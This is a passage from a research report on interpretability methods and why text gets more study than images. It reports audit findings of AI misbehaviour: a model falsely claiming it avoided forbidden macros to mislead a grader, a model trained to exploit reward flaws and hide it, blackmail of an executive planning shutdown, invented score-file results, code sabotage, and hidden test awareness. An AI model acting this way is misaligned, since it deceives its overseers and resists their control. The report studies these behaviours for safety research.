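The team then published its largest collection of dictionaries, which seems at odds with what it had said. The work was probably well advanced when it made that statement, since the technical paper is dated September 2025. In the paper, McDougall and colleagues also say they are less excited about new designs for SAEs than about using them on real problems, and they ask others to compare dictionaries with simpler methods. Trying a finished dictionary takes little effort. Still, the release shows that a laboratory's work can lag well behind its stated priorities, so researchers shouldn't infer either one from the other.

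### Activations turned into sentences

Two interpretability studies that Anthropic published in 2026 describe activations in words, without a learned dictionary. In May, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English. The full paper, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explains how it works. The researchers make two extra copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes an explanation $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

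$$L = \mathbb{E}\, \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. An explanation that omits something important should lead to a worse reconstruction.

This formula does not require the explanations to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The finished versions recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

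Strictly speaking, the method translates an activation instead of decomposing it, because it doesn't produce separate parts that a researcher can switch off one by one. Its practical advantages over a dictionary are that nobody has to label thousands of features and that the explanation can describe something the dictionary has no feature for.

Anthropic used the method in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations showed that the model had settled on Russian as the user's real first language well before it answered. This led the team to faulty training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The explanations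 described this line as a way to mislead the task's grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that a model recognised a test without saying so. They sampled 50 positions from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the explanations mentioned an evaluation. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found such signs in 16 per cent of responses, although the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 26 per cent on a popular coding benchmark and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations. These figures are better for comparing situations than for measuring what the model believed, since sampling 100 positions instead of 50 would probably have raised all of them.

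### An audit with a known answer

The most useful result for the priority debate comes from an auditing game in which an AI auditor had to find the objective behind a model's dozens of odd habits. Anthropic had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores models during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because invented research it had been given claimed that such systems score recipes with chocolate more highly.

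Auditors with the new method succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing any training data. Without the method, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not reliably help. They produced a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting a flawed scoring system.

This is close to the experiment that would best support full decomposition, in which one team of auditors gets a dictionary and another doesn't. In this case, on text, the dictionary failed. The comparison slightly favored the verbalizer. The researchers trained both tools on generic text, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained the invented research. That advantage is legitimate because it would also exist in a real audit. The choice of layer mattered too, as a version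 trained near the middle of the model found the motive but one trained two-thirds of the way through missed it. When auditors could search the text used in the model's initial training, searching alone worked well and the new method added nothing.

The failure weakens the case for building the same kind of dictionary for images, at least as a way to find hidden aims, but not the case for looking inside image-reading models by other means.

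### What images would add to the problem

Anthropic trained its autoencoders on activations from text, and the case studies involve messages, code and tool results. An activation at an image position might be unlike anything the verbalizer saw in training. The verbalizer would probably write a fluent explanation anyway, and it already invents details about text. For example, it wrote that a prompt about a carrot contained a phrase about a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes over specific details, and trust a claim more when it recurs at neighbouring positions. Recurrence might be less informative in a photograph, because neighbouring patches often show the same object.

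If the reconstruction score fell sharply at image positions, researchers would know that the explanations were leaving out a lot, but not whether the missing information mattered. Some of it may be hard to describe in words. If Joseph is right that perception involves many unnamed concepts, a method that has to express everything in English is poorly suited to finding them.

Using the verbalizer on images would also take a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, explaining all 256 image positions that Gemma 3 uses for one photograph would take 76,800 tokens, and explaining 100 screenshots taken by an agent would take about 7.7 million. Anthropic already considers the method too computationally intensive to apply to every token of a long transcript.

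### Words that a model is ready to use

In July Anthropic published a way to read activations as words that takes less compute than earlier methods. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes its title from a neuroscience theory that a small shared channel makes selected information available to the rest of the brain. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for something similar in Claude, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

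The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the last layer, at the same position and at later ones. It averages this effect over a thousand text prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream at the last layer and position $t'$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation makes the model more likely to use, now or later. The logit lens, which Joseph applied to photographs in 2024, is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

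The directions that the lens translates into words affect Claude's answers. When Claude read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" partway through the layers. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6.

When the researchers split the model's representations of various concepts, typically only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance lay along these lens directions. Yet in an experiment where Claude had to name something it had just thought of, swapping that part brought the new answer into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. As with the robots, good reconstruction is not enough, because a dictionary could recover 90 per cent of the variance and still lose most of the part that the model uses to report and reason.

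Anthropic used the lens on several safety problems. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Normally the model never attempted blackmail, but it sometimes did after researchers removed the directions associated with a staged scenario. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the test. During the audit of Opus 4.6, "manipulation" appeared as the model typed invented results into a score file. In a model trained to sabotage code, "secretly" and "fraud" appeared even when its answers looked normal.

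It is less clear how far the study tested images. One of its six introductory examples is Claude recognising an image of a face, which could be a photograph or a face drawn in typed characters, like those Tarng and colleagues used. Only a photograph would show whether the lens works on a vision encoder's output. Either way, one example would be little evidence of reliability. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so, like the autoencoder, it is weak on visual concepts that have no name.

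This may matter less for hidden aims. If an agent decides to deceive a user because of something in a picture, the decision probably involves concepts such as "secretly", which have names. The lens could then detect the decision at the text positions while missing most of what was in the picture.

### Other companies and the workshops

Joseph worked on interpretability at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory. The study of physics in V-JEPA 2, the main result discussed here, is rare in combining a non-language model, a large laboratory and a stated concern with safety. V-JEPA 2 was an obvious choice of subject because it is Meta's own model. One project doesn't show that Meta as a company gives this work priority, any more than Gemma Scope 2 shows that Google DeepMind has decided against it.

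OpenAI, where researchers did much of the early work on vision, has since concentrated on language too. In 2025 its researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, to make the remaining connections easier to trace. At least one of them, speaking personally, has publicly defended the ambitious approach that Google DeepMind's team was abandoning. The field learns more from two strategies than from one, as long as both teams publish.

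Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has worked on a wider range of models. It has decomposed Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and built a demonstration in which users paint pictures with an image generator's features. Goodfire sells to scientists and designers, so it has reasons to look beyond text that don't apply to an alignment team.

Academic researchers have also begun to organise. In 2025 CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision, where Joseph and colleagues presented Prisma. At ICML the following year, *LatentLens* introduced another tool for interpreting what language models represent at image positions. The paper starts from the scientific question of why a model trained only on text adapts so quickly to pictures.

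### What funders asked for

Funders tend to describe the problems and techniques they want to support, and a proposal about images can fit many of these. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. The areas included finding how models represent features, monitoring activations and building benchmarks for interpretability. Another group of areas specifically covered misbehaviour in large language models, so the call emphasised text but did not limit interpretability research to it.

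The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project later that year with about £15 million in funding and partners including Schmidt Sciences. Interpretability is one of many fields in the project's research agenda, which also includes game theory and cryptography.

Such totals show that money was available for interpretability, but not how much of it went to research on images. Finding out would require classifying individual grants, and many would be hard to classify. A grant for studying how a VLM's text positions respond to screenshots could count as work on text, images or both.

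### Counting the researchers

Counts of people also don't separate work on text from work on images. Wiblin reports that mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on pragmatic interpretability, the approach Nanda's team adopted. The two figures are compatible because the second covers only one approach and counts part-time workers as fractions of a full-time worker.

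It is also hard to say who belongs to the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the safety organisations Apollo Research and FAR AI, and universities including MIT and Harvard. The review's list of people associated with pragmatic interpretability includes Anthropic's chief executive and the philosopher David Chalmers, so it can't be used to count the researchers working in the field.

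An exact count might not settle much anyway. In the earlier estimate, the advocate would send a new recruit to images once text had more than 1.7 times as many researchers, while the sceptic would wait for a ratio of 47.5. Suppose the field has 300 researchers. The advocate would choose images if fewer than about 111 of them already worked there, because

$$\frac{300}{1 + 1.7} \approx 111,$$

and the same calculation gives the sceptic a limit of about 6. If the true number is between 7 and 110, the two will disagree even after somebody has counted. The studies described in this report already have far more than six authors between them, so the sceptic would almost certainly choose text. The advocate would probably choose images, unless the count included everyone in computer vision who has ever trained an SAE.

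### Why text gets more attention

A lack of resources is the easiest explanation to check. To train dictionaries for the image positions of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 8 billion activations per layer, Google DeepMind would need about 31 million pictures, because each picture supplies 256 activations per layer. With 2,560 numbers per activation at 4 bytes each, one layer would take 82 terabytes, and all 34 layers would take about 2.8 petabytes. That is 2.5 per cent of the 110 petabytes the company stored for Gemma Scope 2. The estimate leaves out computing time and covers only the residual stream, but Google DeepMind could have stored this much data.

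For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained existing dictionaries a little further on conversations, which was cheaper than training new ones. Batra and colleagues later did much the same for vision-language models on a modest scale. Cost is a much better explanation for why university groups study small models and seldom build a complete set of dictionaries.

Existing tools matter more for these groups. Venhoff, Kravets and Batra, each with colleagues, all worked on models that already had text dictionaries, so Google DeepMind's spending on text has both supported and shaped some of the best work on images. Researchers study how well text features transfer partly because they can download those features, and a model without a published dictionary gets less attention, however important it is.

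Laboratories build their own tools, so their priorities better explain what they choose to study. Nanda and colleagues chose problems for their relevance to advanced AI, and their examples involve hidden goals and misalignment. Anthropic built its methods to audit models for deception and concealed awareness of testing. These priorities are sensible, but they don't quite amount to a judgement that images are unimportant. The laboratories already had staged emails, coding tasks and question sets in text, so they naturally tried new tools on those first. A laboratory that mostly tests for misbehaviour in text will mostly find it there, and text will keep looking like the right place to work.

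Career incentives may push in the same direction, since a student who hopes to join a safety team has good reason to publish on the problems those teams work on. This explanation is plausible but has little direct evidence, and some researchers clearly don't follow these incentives. Nanda, for example, co-authored Venhoff and colleagues' study of images while leading a team named after language models.

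The division of labour between fields explains much of the remaining gap in attention to images. Computer-vision researchers decompose image-reading models without calling it alignment. For example, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) apply sparse autoencoders to vision-language models in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*. They filed the paper under computer vision, and its abstract opens with how well these models caption images and answer questions about them. A count of alignment papers alone would miss it and understate how much attention images get.

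This work answers some of the questions that alignment researchers care about, but not enough for them to leave images to the computer-vision groups and keep their own people on text. Much of what is known about whether text features respond to images comes from academic groups, but their studies mostly measure captions, edits, refusals and the removal of nudity. Laboratories run most of the tests for concealed aims, and their published examples are mostly in text. Concealment triggered by the content of an image is outside the main work of both groups, and neither has a strong reason of its own to look for it.

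Anthropic could begin to close that gap with materials it already has. It could give Claude the emails from the blackmail scenario as screenshots, run the Jacobian lens at the text positions that follow, and check whether "fake" and "blackmail" still appear.
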